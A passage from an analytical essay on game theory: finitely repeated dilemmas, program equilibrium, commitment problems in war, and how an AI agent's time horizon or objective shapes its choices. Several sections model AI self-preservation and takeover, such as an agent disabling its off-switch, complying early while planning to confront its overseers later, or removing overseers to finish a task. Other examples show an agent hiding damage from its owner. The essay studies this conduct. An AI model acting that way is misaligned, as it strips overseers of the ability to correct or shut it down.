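One objection, noted by Benoît and Krishna (1998), is that an amount that is trivial over 1,000 days may be large compared with what a firm can still earn on day 999, so it is odd for the firm to ignore it then. Conlon (1996), in *Cooperation for pennies*, avoids part of this difficulty by using games in which players vary their behaviour by degrees instead of choosing between two options. In these games, very small departures from optimal play support full cooperation until very near the end.

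Unequal players need punishments of different lengths. In *Approximate perfect equilibria in finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with asymmetric players*, Parilina, Pisareva and Zaccour (2026) study firms that punish a first betrayal for a limited time and then forgive it. The punishment must last long enough to cancel the gain from cheating, and enough days must remain afterwards for the victim to prefer cooperating again to continuing to retaliate. With the workshop's payoffs, one day of mutual cheating cancels the gain if the workshop does not discount future payoffs, but three days are necessary if its discount factor is 0.6. With that discount factor, in a ten-day contract with a patient sawmill, no limited punishment works for a betrayal after day five, and the firms cheat until the end.

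### When the players cannot count to the last round

A player must keep track of the date to cheat on exactly the tenth day. Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* models players as machines with a limited number of internal states. A machine's current state determines what it does today and, together with the partner's action, which state it enters next. Tit-for-tat needs two states, one for honesty and one for cheating.

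A machine with eight states that deals honestly with an honest partner for eight days will do so forever, because by then it has either been through all its states or started to repeat itself. A machine that cheats first must therefore do so by day eight. Against the grim strategy, cheating on day eight of a ten-day contract earns 7 × 3 + 5 + 2 × 1 = 28, and cheating earlier earns less, while honesty on all ten days earns 30. So two firms limited to eight states can both play the grim strategy and trade honestly on all ten days, including the last.

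Neyman's theorem covers much larger machines. In a long enough game, an equilibrium close to full cooperation exists even when both machines have far more states than there are rounds, provided the smaller machine's number of states grows more slowly than an exponential function of the game's length. Once both machines are exponentially large, the players defect throughout, as they would with no limit on size. Limited machines can also defect throughout in equilibrium, since a machine that always defects needs only one state.

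### When agents can read each other's programs

Every result so far assumes that the players cannot commit themselves in advance. They can if they are programs that can read each other's code before they act. The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed such games in 2004 under the name program equilibrium.

Conitzer and Oesterheld give an example of a prisoner's dilemma with no later round. Two charitable funds each have their last $10,000 to spend. Both value a dollar spent on the climate at 2, and each values a dollar spent on its own town's streets at 3. If both clean their own streets, each gets 30,000. If both give to the climate, each gets 40,000, but either could do better by cleaning its own streets while the other gives to the climate.

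In the simplest solution, which resembles some of Danielson's programs, each owner submits a program that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against anything else. Neither owner then gains by submitting a different program. But if the two programs differ by even a single extra space or a line of code about a different town, they defect against each other.

Later versions don't need identical programs. Some cooperate if they can prove that their opponent will cooperate. Another cooperates with a small probability, such as 1%, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, but every level has a 1% chance of stopping with cooperation. The chain therefore ends eventually, and each level copies the cooperation from the level below, so both programs cooperate. Against a program that always defects,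 this program cooperates only 1% of the time. With the workshop's payoffs, the defector would get about 1.04 instead of the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation.

Since these programs cooperate even in a single round, they cooperate on the last day, so there is no last-day betrayal to spread to earlier days. But besides reading the workshop's program, the sawmill must be able to verify that the text is complete, that this program controls the workshop's actions, and that nobody can replace it after the sawmill reads it and before the workshop acts. For the later versions, the sawmill must also be able to prove or simulate what the program will do. That is much harder with a large neural network than with a few lines of code, and a simulation is informative only if the program behaves the same way when it runs for real.

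Conitzer and Oesterheld also describe disarmament, in which players take turns giving up some of their options, and each waits for proof of the other's last step before taking their own. The steps must be ordered so that neither side ever has a reason to stop, and some games have no such order.

The ability to commit can also make conflict worse. In the game of chicken, Clifton's example, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, unless the other driver has just done the same. Agents that can read each other's commitments may therefore race to commit to threats.

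### What people do when they know the end

Friedman and Oprea review experiments with ten-round games, in which most experienced subjects cooperate at first. Cooperation starts to break down around the fifth round and is rare after the eighth. Dal Bó (2005) compared fixed-length games with games of the same expected length that could end at random after any round. People cooperated more when the end was random and when another round was more likely, with cooperation rates above 50% in the most favourable case.

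*Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) combines a meta-analysis of earlier experiments with a new experiment that used games of four and eight rounds. Features such as the payoffs and the number of rounds significantly affected early cooperation, although backward induction implies that they should not. Over many games, subjects settled on cooperating up to a certain round and then defecting, and that round moved earlier with practice.

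Most such experiments last an hour or two, which is too short to show whether betrayal eventually spreads all the way to the first round. Mao and colleagues (2017) had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games each over twenty weekdays. The first betrayal came earlier and earlier for about a week, then stopped shifting. About 40% of the players kept cooperating until late in the game even though it lowered their earnings, and a learning model predicted that a large enough minority of such players could stop the unravelling permanently.

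The experiments do not settle why cooperation lasts. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues directly and found that it predicts behaviour well. But Friedman and Oprea cite a 1996 experiment by Russell Cooper and others in which cooperation fell steadily instead of collapsing near the end, and some subjects cooperated even in the last round, when a reputation is worthless. Neither reputation nor altruism explained the whole pattern. Ignorance of other people's behaviour is also an unlikely explanation, because Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel, in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, found that subjects' stated expectations of their partners were generally accurate, including about how play differs when the end is known.

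How quickly players can respond to each other has the clearest effect. Friedman and Oprea paired students for games of exactly 60 seconds, with a visible countdown and more than 30 games per session. The only difference between conditions was how often players could change their choice. Among experienced subjects, both players cooperated about 80% of the time when they could switch at any moment, about 30% when the minute was divided into eight rounds, and never when each could choose only once. In later sessions the minute was divided into between two and 60 rounds, and cooperation rose almost in proportion as the rounds got shorter. With one-second rounds, a player who cheats gains for only a second before the partner responds. Radner's reasoning explains why people then wait to cheat, since waiting too long loses them almost nothing.

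### When one side can destroy the other

All the subjects in these experiments could respond to a betrayal in the next round, but a sawmill that the workshop has destroyed cannot. Quick reactions, limited retaliation and the threat of mutual punishment therefore no longer protect it, and somebody else would have to punish the workshop. Suppose a smith whom the workshop cannot overpower will trade with the workshop for four days after the sawmill's contract ends, but only if the mill is still standing. The workshop would make a profit of 2 a day from this trade. Seizing the mill's property on day ten would gain the workshop 7 but lose it the 8 it would have made from the smith, so the mill is safe. This protection fails if the workshop can overpower the smith too.

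Reputation can still sustain trade, but it can also harm the weaker side. In the ten-day contract, the sawmill earns 2 a day, loses 10 in a seizure and can leave before any day begins. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the workshop is a kind that never seizes anything, there is an equilibrium in which even a calculating workshop is certain to trade on the first six days, because its honest record keeps the sawmill there. During the last four days, the calculating workshop may seize the property at any time, and the sawmill may leave. A longer contract only adds safe days at the beginning. Even if the sawmill put the chance at 1%, the danger would be confined to the last 26 days.

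In this ten-day equilibrium, the workshop destroys the sawmill about 33% of the time. If the sawmill had known the workshop was calculating, it would have left before the first day and survived. The sawmill still gains by staying, earning about 12 on average after counting the risk of a seizure. But that average treats destruction as a loss of 10, and for a person or a society, perhaps no amount of earlier trade could make up for being destroyed.

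An uncertain end date protects the sawmill even if the mill does nothing, because the workshop risks losing later profit by seizing it too soon. With the two notices, a workshop that sees even odds of the contract running another five days gets 10 by seizing a passive mill on the date of its notice and 14 on average by waiting, so it waits. If its notice gives the true date, the contract ends and the mill survives. If its notice is five days too early, the workshop learns the true date when the contract continues, and seizes the mill on the last day. Private doubt therefore saves the mill only when the workshop, the stronger side, stays in doubt.

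An agent that settles for a nearly optimal result would also spare the mill if it could ignore the 7 it gives up by not seizing on the last day. Over 1,000 days, that averages 0.007 a day. But the amount grows with the victim's wealth, and if the mill's property were worth 10,000, the workshop would be giving up almost 10 a day. Limited memory protects the mill even less. A capable agent can use a calendar to keep track of the date, and even a machine with eight states, which cannot wait until day ten to seize, earns 31 by seizing on day eight, more than the 30 it gets from ten days of honest trade.

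Readable and binding programs hold up best, because they prevent the betrayal rather than respond to it. If the workshop could prove that it was unable to seize the property, a sawmill free to leave would stay for all ten days, and both firms would gain. The restraint would have to be part of the workshop itself, because no court could enforce it. The workshop has this reason to bind itself only while the sawmill can leave. If the sawmill is trapped, the workshop earns more by remaining able to seize the property.

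## Whether a long future favours peace or a first strike

The longer the workshop and the sawmill could trade, the more the sawmill was worth to the workshop, so a patient workshop had more reason not to harm it. But patience gives an agent more reason to attack a rival it must spend resources guarding against, because victory ends spending that would otherwise last as long as the rivalry.

### Two rivals and the cost of staying armed

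Suppose two equally strong timber firms dispute a forest that yields 100 a year, and no court can decide who owns it. In peacetime, each firm takes half the timber and spends 20 a year on guards, so it nets 30. If either attacks, neither firm nets anything that year, and each has an even chance of winning. From then on, the winner takes all 100 a year and needs no guards, while the loser gets nothing. War therefore gives each firm nothing in the first year and an expected 50 in each later year.

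| Years that count | Value of peace to each firm | Value of war in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0 |
| 2 | 60 | 50 |
| 3 | 90 | 100 |
| 10 | 300 | 450 |

If the rivalry has no last year and the discount factor is d, peace is worth 30/(1 − d) and war is worth 50d/(1 − d), so war is worth more when d is above 0.6.

War works like an investment here. Each firm gives up 30 this year and gains an average of 20 in every later year, because nobody has to pay for guards any more. In the seizure example, by contrast, the workshop gained 10 at once and lost 3 a day afterwards. An impatient agent therefore destroys the sawmill and leaves the rival alone, while a patient agent spares the sawmill and attacks the rival.

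A known end also has the opposite effect. Under a fixed deadline, the firms fight at the start or not at all, and with only two years left, the savings would no longer cover the cost of a war. With a receding horizon of three years, a firm attacks immediately, because the war comes at the start of its plan, unlike the seizure of the sawmill's property.

Both firms could do better by dismissing their guards and sharing the forest. Each would then get 50 a year, which is better than war at any discount factor. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that under very broad conditions both sides would prefer some settlement to a destructive fight. Rational states may still fight because they have private information about their own strength and resolve, which they have reason to misrepresent, or because they face a commitment problem. The timber firms have a commitment problem.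 Neither can trust the other to keep the deal, because a firm that dismissed its guards could lose the forest to one that had secretly kept some. The threat of later punishment would not deter cheating, because the loser could not carry it out.

### How arms and damage change the result

The timber example is a case of a model by McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*. In their model, war pays when

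d > L/(L + A),

where L is the income that a war destroys and A is what the two sides together spend on arms each year. The firms' war destroys 60 of the first year's timber, and the remaining 40 only covers the cost of the guards. With L = 60 and A = 40, the threshold is 0.6. One firm can't prevent the war by paying the other, because above this threshold their joint peacetime income of 60 a year is too small to give both of them what they expect from fighting.

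If each firm spent 10 on guards instead of 20, the threshold would rise to 0.75, and at 5 each it would be about 0.86. The formula does not depend on which side is more likely to win. A powerful agent may need no protection from its neighbours. If neither side spends anything on arms, the threshold is 1, so the agent has no reason of this kind to attack, though it may have others, such as wanting a neighbour's land.

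Patient rivals also buy more arms, because control of the forest is worth more to them. In McBride and Skaperdas's model, if a war destroys half of a year's income, raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.95 more than doubles each side's spending on arms. If the timber firms could choose how many guards to hire, and each firm's chance of winning equalled its share of all the guards, war would be more profitable than peace at any discount factor above about 0.48.

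Economists had found similar effects earlier. In *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996) showed that conflict can waste more when the sides value the future more, when their resources can grow faster and when fighting is more effective. In *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) added that the rewards of war can compound if an advantage over an opponent today leads to a further advantage tomorrow.

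These results depend on how much of the prize survives the fighting. In the timber example, the forest recovers after one year. If the war permanently cut its yield from 100 to 60 or less, the winner's average income would be no higher than in peacetime, so war would never pay, however patient the firms were. *The Costs of Conflict* (Smith and colleagues, 2014) questions another assumption, that a war does the same damage however heavily armed the sides are. If more arms cause more destruction, cooperation becomes more likely.

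President Dwight Eisenhower considered a first strike on the Soviet Union in a 1953 letter, which Powell (2006) quotes in *War as a Commitment Problem*. Eisenhower apparently thought that deterrence would work, but feared that paying for it indefinitely would lead to war or to some form of dictatorship. He asked whether the United States' duty to future generations might then require it to start a war at the best moment. The United States never launched a first strike, but the letter shows that concern for the distant future can lead a leader to consider one.

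### When the balance of power is shifting

A strong agent may also attack a weaker one because the weaker one is growing. Suppose the older of two timber firms has an 80% chance of winning a fight today, but will have only a 40% chance from next year, when the younger firm's guards finish training. This time the guards cost nothing, and a fight would permanently ruin a tenth of the forest, leaving a yield of 90 a year.

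If the older firm attacks now, it can expect 0.8 × 90 = 72 a year. If it waits, it gets at most 100 this year. From next year, the younger firm could expect 0.6 × 90 = 54 a year from fighting, so it won't accept less, and the older firm is left with at most 46. Attacking now is better when

72/(1 − d) > 100 + 46d/(1 − d), which means d > 0.52.

An older firm with a discount factor of 0.5 would wait, while one with a discount factor of 0.9 would attack.

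Both firms would gain if the younger one promised the older one 75 a year forever. The younger firm would keep 25 a year, which is more than the 18 it can expect from fighting now. But next year it would have to settle for 25 when it could get 54 by fighting, so the older firm has no reason to believe the promise.

Fearon described three kinds of commitment problem that lead to war, and Powell shows that the same mechanism underlies all three. A preventive war, like the older firm's attack, happens because one side expects to become weaker. A pre-emptive war happens because striking first brings an advantage, and a side that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to do so. In the third case, the sides bargain over something that is itself a source of power, such as the Golan Heights before the 1967 war, so giving it up makes the next demand harder to resist.

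If very patient sides lose a share c of all later income by fighting, war becomes unavoidable in each case once one side's chance of winning shifts by more than c/(1 − c). A shift of just over 11 percentage points is enough if war destroys a tenth of that income, but no shift is large enough if it destroys half. The speed of the shift also matters. If the older firm's chance fell only from 80% to 72%, it could keep almost 75 a year without fighting and would prefer peace at any discount factor.

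Long wars suggest that private information does not fully explain war. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, according to figures Powell cites. By that time both sides had usually learned much about each other's strength, yet they kept fighting. Powell also argues that Britain moved towards war in the late 1930s as it became more certain about Hitler's aims, because it concluded that it could not satisfy them.

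An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies Fearon's two explanations of war to states competing to build superintelligence. It argues that both, especially the commitment problem, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state succeeds. The risk depends on how suddenly the technology would change the balance of power and whether other states could see the change coming.

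An agent that is powerful now but expects its neighbours to catch up may attack them while they are still harmless. The further ahead it looks, the more reason it has to do so. An AI that disables its off-switch because its overseers might use it later has a similar motive.

### Why patient sides take longer to agree

A long future can also make it harder to reach a deal that both sides would keep. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) models this in two stages. The sides first choose between two deals, and each side holds out for the one that favours it. Once one side gives way, they play an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each can keep to the deal or cheat.

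Patience helps in the second stage because the loss of future cooperation deters cheating. It hurts in the first stage because the better deal is worth more to a patient side, which will benefit from it for longer, and waiting a year to get it seems less of a sacrifice.

Suppose two firms could earn 100 a year between them by cooperating. One deal gives the first firm 60 and the second 40, and the other reverses these shares. Until they agree, each loses 10 a year. If neither gives way at the start, Fearon's formula gives an average delay of 0.2/r years, where r is their yearly discount rate. The delay is one year at a rate of 20%, four years at 5% and 20 years at 1%.

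However, the delay loses firms the same share of the value of an immediate agreement, a fifth, at each of these rates. More patient firms wait longer, but they also value the eventual deal more. The model also has equilibria in which one side gives way immediately.

How easily the sides can monitor a deal affects both stages. If a side could cheat for a long time before the other noticed, neither deal might hold, and the sides would have no reason to bargain seriously. Better monitoring makes more deals possible, which gives the sides more to argue over. Fearon suggests this may explain the early Cold War arms competition better than theories in which cheating is the main obstacle.

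Delays in bargaining can make war more attractive. If the timber firms spend ten years arguing over how to disarm, they pay for guards the whole time, so a firm that expects a long argument may prefer to fight at the start.

### An experiment on war and the length of the future

McBride and Skaperdas tested their model on 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each match, two students competed for 100 points a round, and each spent 30 on arms. They chose once, at the beginning, between "split" and "flip". If both chose to split, each netted 20 points in every round. If either chose to flip, the computer picked a winner at random. In the first round the conflict destroyed 30 points, so the winner netted 40 and the loser lost 30. The winner received 100 in every later round, and the loser received nothing.

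After each round, the computer determined at random whether the match would continue. The students knew the continuation probability before they chose. The model predicts conflict when that probability is above one third.

| Continuation probability | Average points from peace | Average points from conflict | Students who chose conflict | Matches that ended in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 49% |
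| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 87% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 92% |

Either student in a match could start a conflict alone, so the share of matches that ended in conflict was higher than the share of students who chose it. Even when conflict lowered average earnings for both students, just over a quarter of choices were for conflict, which was enough to prevent peace in about half the matches.

In all three sessions, students chose conflict clearly more often when the continuation probability was 0.5 than when it was 0. The further increase at 0.75 was small overall and appeared in only one session. Some students may have been unwilling to gamble, and others may not have understood the game. Of the 52 who explained afterwards why a longer match made conflict more attractive, 35 had chosen conflict more often in both longer conditions than in single-round matches, compared with only 4 of the other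 20.

In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó had found the opposite effect in a prisoner's dilemma with the same three continuation probabilities. The two experiments are good evidence that the effect of a longer future depends on the game. They are weaker evidence about how often real rivals would fight, because the students in McBride and Skaperdas's experiment could not reduce their arms or negotiate different shares, and those who lost a conflict lost only points.

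### When somebody else may be watching

The models so far contain only two parties, but a real attacker may not know who else is nearby. This uncertainty is central to the Dark Forest argument, named after a 2008 novel by Liu Cixin. According to this argument, a civilisation that detects another should strike it immediately, before the other can do the same.

Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, examines how far this argument holds when an agent can never be sure it has found everyone who might act. The agent has located one other agent and can strike it, collaborate with it or do neither. The first agent wants to survive for as many time steps as possible on average. An agent it has not seen may attack it, help it or strike the agent it has located, and may base this decision on what the first agent did.

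In Dam's main example, the located agent is a known aggressor, which seems to be the best case for striking first. The aggressor attacks in every step from the second on, and each attack has a 99% chance of success. The first agent's strike has a 90% chance of destroying the aggressor. Even if nobody attacks, the first agent has only a 90% chance of surviving each step.

Suppose the first step and two later ones count. If no unseen agent acts, an agent that strikes is present at the start of 2.63 steps on average, compared with 1.91 for an agent that does neither. Striking is therefore better by 0.722 steps.

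Now suppose that an unseen agent destroys the aggressor before it can attack. If the first agent has waited, the unseen agent protects it, and if the first agent has struck, the unseen agent attacks it. In the most extreme version, waiting gives the agent almost 2.8 steps and striking gives it about 1.9, so waiting is better by 0.9. If w is the probability that an unseen agent acts, striking is still better on average when

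(1 − w) × 0.722 > w × 0.9, which means w < 0.445.

With n later steps, the threshold is m/(m + 0.9(n − 1)), where m is the advantage of striking when no unseen agent acts.

| Later steps | Advantage of striking if no unseen agent acts | Greatest advantage of waiting if one does | Highest probability at which striking is sure to remain better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.9 | 0.445 |
| 6 | 2.98 | 4.5 | 0.398 |
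| 200 | 7.29 | 179.1 | 0.039 |

Striking the aggressor gains the agent only a few steps, even over a long horizon, because the other dangers it faces will probably destroy it anyway. An unseen ally could remove those dangers too, which would be worth more the further ahead the agent looked. If the agent counts two hundred later steps, even a 4% chance that an unseen agent will act makes the case for striking doubtful.

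When the probability exceeds the relevant threshold, waiting is better under some beliefs about what unseen agents would do, but not necessarily under all of them. An agent with good reason to think that any unseen neighbour would ignore its choice could still favour striking.

The steep fall also depends on the possibility that unseen agents will help almost perfectly. If they never help, the three thresholds are 0.471, 0.473 and 0.474, so a longer horizon makes almost no difference. If no unseen agent is near enough to respond before the fifth of six later steps, the threshold rises from 0.398 to 0.768.

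Dam does not conclude that restraint is always safer. The case for collaborating with a reliable partner is uncertain in the same way, with a threshold of 0.459 over sixty later steps. A strike can also protect the agent that carries it out. If the strike reveals the agent to a weak attacker, who attacks before a strong one does, the strong attacker may expect the agent to be gone already and go elsewhere. In one seven-step example, the agent survives for an average of 4.87 steps if it strikes, compared with 1.97 if it neither strikes nor collaborates.

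A possible witness also weakens the case for war between the two timber firms, because an agent that is powerful against every neighbour it knows about may still be vulnerable to one it has not found. Suppose there is a chance w that an unseen third party will take the forest from whichever firm wins, but will leave both alone if they keep the peace. Over three years, war is then worth 100(1 − w) to each firm and peace is still worth 90, so a risk above 10% is enough to prevent war. If there is no last year and the discount factor is 0.9, the firms would fight unless the risk were above a third. Patience makes them more willing to take this risk because the third party can only punish them.

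### What verification and commitment could remove

Advanced AI systems could fight costly conflicts because of private information or an inability to commit, the two causes Fearon identified for war between states. They could also fail to coordinate, for example if each commits to a threat expecting the other to give way. Or they could want conflict for its own sake, as a spiteful agent does when it values another's losses.

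Better verification could remove much of the danger from private information. If the two timber firms were AI systems that could inspect each other's guards and accounts, neither could gain by exaggerating its strength. If the inspections continued, they could also dismiss their guards and share the full 100 a year. Even partial disarmament would help. Cutting each firm's spending on guards from 20 to 5 raises the discount factor above which war is more profitable than peace, from 0.6 to 0.86.

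The growing firm needs a way to commit to its future conduct, because its present strength does not show what it will do next year. If its program fixed the payment of 75 a year, and the older firm could read that program and be sure that nobody would change it, the older firm would have no reason to attack. The growing firm would have to commit while it was still weak, because by next year it would gain by refusing.

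AI systems may not have these abilities when they need them. Early in a period of rapid competition, an agent that reveals how it works could expose weaknesses that a rival might exploit before any agreement takes effect. Systems that faithfully pursue their owners' wishes could still fight a war that no owner wanted if their developers gave them a way of bargaining that cannot solve these problems.

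The ability to commit does not prevent coordination failures and, as in the game of chicken, can make them worse. Verification also cannot make peace attractive to an agent that values the other side's destruction. Developers would have to prevent that preference from forming, for instance by avoiding training environments that reward an AI for making others worse off.

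## Whether the goal is finite or endless

The period an agent's goal covers can differ from how long its dealings with others last. The agent running the workshop could trade with the sawmill for a century but count only the profit from the first ten days. Another agent could hold a ten-day contract and care about profits a century later. Whether the sawmill survives can therefore depend on the period the agent's goal covers, even when the trade, the property and the balance of power stay the same.

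### One act under four objectives

Suppose the workshop agent has some waste varnish. It can pay a carter 1 to remove the varnish, or pour it into an old pit for free. If it uses the pit, the varnish will reach the stream in thirty days and stop the saw, ending trade worth 3 a day. The damage may be permanent, or the stream may recover after 1,000 days.

| What the agent counts | Gain from using the pit | Loss if trade ends for good | Loss if trade stops for 1,000 days |
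|---|---|---|---|
| Total profit over ten days | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Discounted profit without end (d = 0.9) | 1 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| Long-run average profit | 0 | 3 a day | 0 |
| Ten tables, made once | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent with a deadline uses the pit. With d = 0.9, the discounting agent values the lost trade at 3 × 0.9³⁰/(1 − 0.9) = 1.27, so it pays the carter. With d = 0.8, it would value the same loss at only 0.02 and use the pit. The averaging agent avoids permanent damage but is indifferent to 1,000 days without trade. The agent that only has to make ten tables has no preference between the pit and the carter, unless the pit makes the tables easier to finish.

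These figures include only the workshop's own losses. If the varnish ran into the well of a village that buys nothing from the workshop, none of the four agents would lose anything by using the pit. The form of an objective protects others only when harming them lowers the agent's own score.

### Harm that falls after a deadline

A discounting agent can ignore a distant harm, but a large enough harm will still change its choice. With d = 0.8, it would pay the carter if the lost trade were about 54 times as valuable. The agent with a ten-day deadline gives damage on day thirty a weight of zero, so no amount of damage that day would change its choice, even when the damage is certain and irreversible.

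The deadline also gives the agent a reason to delay harm instead of preventing it. If the varnish would reach the stream on day eight, the agent would lose three days of trade, worth 9. It would pay 0.5 for a clay seal that holds the varnish back until day eleven, because the seal is cheaper than the carter.

On the other hand, the agent has no reason to cause harm that benefits it only after the deadline. It wouldn't use any resources today to own the stream on day thirty. The danger comes from acts that benefit the agent before the deadline and cause damage afterwards.

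The owner could correct this by inspecting the premises on the last evening and deducting the estimated cost of any damage still to come. The agent would then account for later harm, but only harm the owner was likely to find, so it would gain by hiding the pit.

### Discounting does not set a limit on growth

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes the choice of horizon as the only significant arbitrary element in its model of an ideal agent. A fixed lifetime is hard to set in advance, because people often decide how long to run an agent by looking at its results. Discounting removes the sharp cut-off, but somebody still has to choose the discount factor d, which sets an arbitrary time scale of 1/(1 − d).

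A discounting agent can still plan to expand in the far future, even though gains that far off are worth almost nothing to it now. As the philosopher Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will*, discounting shrinks the resources spent on expanding by the same factor. Suppose that in any year the workshop can spend 1 on an extension that yields 2 one year later. At d = 0.9, the yield is worth 1.8 at the time of spending, so the agent builds. It also plans to build a century from now, because discounting back to today shrinks the 1 and the 1.8 equally. Only an agent with d below 0.5 would decline, and it would decline in every year.

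Some discount functions also make an agent more patient as it ages. One is power discounting, which Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) describe in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation*. It can weight the reward at step t by 1/t², which makes the agent's effective horizon roughly equal to its age.

This matters in Saklakov's model of an AI that can remove its overseers. If the risk of shutdown were 1% per step, an AI with these weights would give up at most about 2 steps' reward on its tenth step to remove that risk, but up to about 60 on its hundredth. If a takeover meant losing 30 steps' reward, the AI would comply at first and confront its overseers later. It would have planned this from the start, so its early compliance would be poor evidence of what it would do later.

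### Long-run averages ignore any finite loss

An agent that maximises its long-run average reward can still neglect the people it depends on, even though it has no deadline and doesn't favour earlier rewards. No finite period affects the average, so the agent can disregard a disaster that lasts a very long time but eventually ends. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) gives the example of medical treatment, where doctors want patients to survive until discharge but also care about their condition before then.

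Suppose the workshop could permanently raise its profit from 3 to 3.01 a day by rebuilding the stream, but the work would stop all trade for 1,000 days. The averaging agent would rebuild the stream. A discounting agent would do so only if d¹⁰⁰⁰ were at least 3/3.01, which requires an effective horizon of about 300,000 days, or more than 800 years.

The averaging agent is harmless in some cases where an impatient agent is not. It would never seize the sawmill's property for a one-time gain of 10, because that gain adds nothing to its long-run average and the lost trade lowers that average by 3. But it would attack the rival timber firm, because war yields an expected average of 50 a year and armed peace yields 30. It would attack even if the war lasted a century, provided the forest recovered afterwards.

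An agent that maximises its long-run average reward has an even more extreme attitude to shutdown. If it complies, and its overseers have some constant chance of shutting it down at each step, they will almost certainly do so eventually, which makes its average zero. A takeover with a one-in-a-million chance of lasting success gives it a positive average, so it attempts one. However, if surviving opponents would still have some constant chance of destroying it at each step after a takeover, both averages are zero and the agent has no reason to prefer either choice.

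Ties of this kind are common. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes that what happens before the long run doesn't affect the average, so many policies can be equally good. One remedy, bias optimality, ranks the policies with the best average by the total they gain or lose relative to that average along the way. Another, Blackwell optimality, requires a policy to be best for every discount factor close enough to 1.

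Either remedy would stop the workshop from closing the stream for 1,000 days without any benefit, because that would lose it 3,000 in trade. But both still put the long-run average first, so neither would stop it from closing the stream for a permanent gain as small as 0.01 a day.

### A target to be met once

Bostrom argues that an agent with a finite goal may keep acquiring resources after reaching it. His example is an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that it had counted correctly and that each one met the specification. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but if checking had no relevant drawback and nothing else served the goal better, the agent would continue and keep acquiring resources to do so.

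The strength of this motive depends on how much the agent gains from each check and how much it loses by making it. Suppose success is worth 1 to the table-making agent, and it is already 99.9% sure of success. Even perfect certainty would be worth only another 0.001. A check that raises its confidence to 99.99% is worth 0.0009, and the next one, which raises it to 99.999%, is worth 0.00009. If each check reduces the agent's payoff by 0.0005, it carries out the first and then stops.

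A small penalty on effort is therefore enough, but it has to cover everything the agent uses. If the owner penalizes the agent for its working hours but not for using other people's property, the agent may still take the sawmill's machinery to build a better testing device.

The agent must also avoid risks to the tables. Suppose that taking the machinery would raise its confidence to 99.99%, but carry a 0.1% chance that the neighbours retaliate by burning the workshop and everything in it. Its overall chance of success would be 0.9999 × 0.999, or about 99.89%, which is lower than before. An agent that is nearly certain of success therefore has little reason to gamble. Others need this protection most against a powerful agent, but it is weakest there because such an agent faces no effective retaliation.

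An agent that has to make ten tables, with no deadline, has much more to gain from removing its overseers while the tables are unfinished. If it makes one table a day and faces a 1% daily risk of shutdown, it has a 90.4% chance of completing all ten. Successfully removing the overseers first would raise this to 100%, and the lost day wouldn't matter because there is no deadline. At the same risk, an agent that maximized profit over ten days would never confront its overseers, because it would lose more profit from the missed day than from the risk of shutdown. However, the table-maker would need a better than 90.4% chance of success to attempt a takeover, whereas a very patient profit-maker might accept a 1% chance.

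The wording of the target also affects whether the goal is finite. An agent that must make ten tables can accept shutdown once it is sure enough that they exist, but one that must keep ten tables in good condition has an endless goal and needs to guard them.

Gallow finds in *Instrumental Divergence* that agents with randomly chosen desires are also biased towards choices that leave less to chance. This is a tendency across many possible goals, so it doesn't determine how much a particular agent would give up for certainty.

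The owner could set a threshold, so that any plan with at least a 99% chance of success counts as fully successful. The agent then gains nothing by going from 99.9% to 99.99%, but it also loses nothing, so it ranks a plan that includes seizing the sawmill's property equally with one that leaves the mill alone. A small penalty for effort would make it choose the easier plan, so it would steal timber if stealing took two hours and earning the money to buy it took twelve.

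A date would limit the checking in another way. If the owner counts only the tables in the house on the tenth evening, equipment that arrives on day eleven is useless to the agent. *Superintelligence 12*, a guide for a reading group on Bostrom's later book, similarly notes that short horizons and goals that take few resources to meet make long-term investment in infrastructure less valuable than working directly on the task.

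### Plans that keep moving

Designers can combine a receding horizon with any of these ways of scoring rewards. Because the agent makes a new plan at every step, it keeps postponing acts that belong at the end of a plan and immediately carries out those that belong at the beginning.

The table shows how this applies to the workshop that can seize the sawmill's property and to the timber firm with an armed rival. Each step is a day for the workshop and a year for the timber firm.

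| Steps the agent looks ahead | Workshop and sawmill | Two timber firms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seizes at once | Keeps the peace |
| 2 | Plans to seize on the second day, but never does | Keeps the peace |
| 3 | Plans to seize on the third day, but never does | Attacks at once |
| 10 | Plans to seize on the tenth day, but never does | Attacks at once |

Only a planner that looks two steps ahead is peaceful in both cases, and this depends on the numbers. If each timber firm spent 30 a year on guards instead of 20, two years of peace would be worth 40 and war would be worth 50. The two-step planner would then attack its rival, and no horizon would protect both the rival and the sawmill.

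The sawmill's safety also depends on its property keeping its value. If the property's value fell from 10 to 6 overnight, trading today and seizing tomorrow would bring in 3 + 6 = 9, less than the 10 from seizing now, so the two-step planner would seize the property today.

### Why the plan changes

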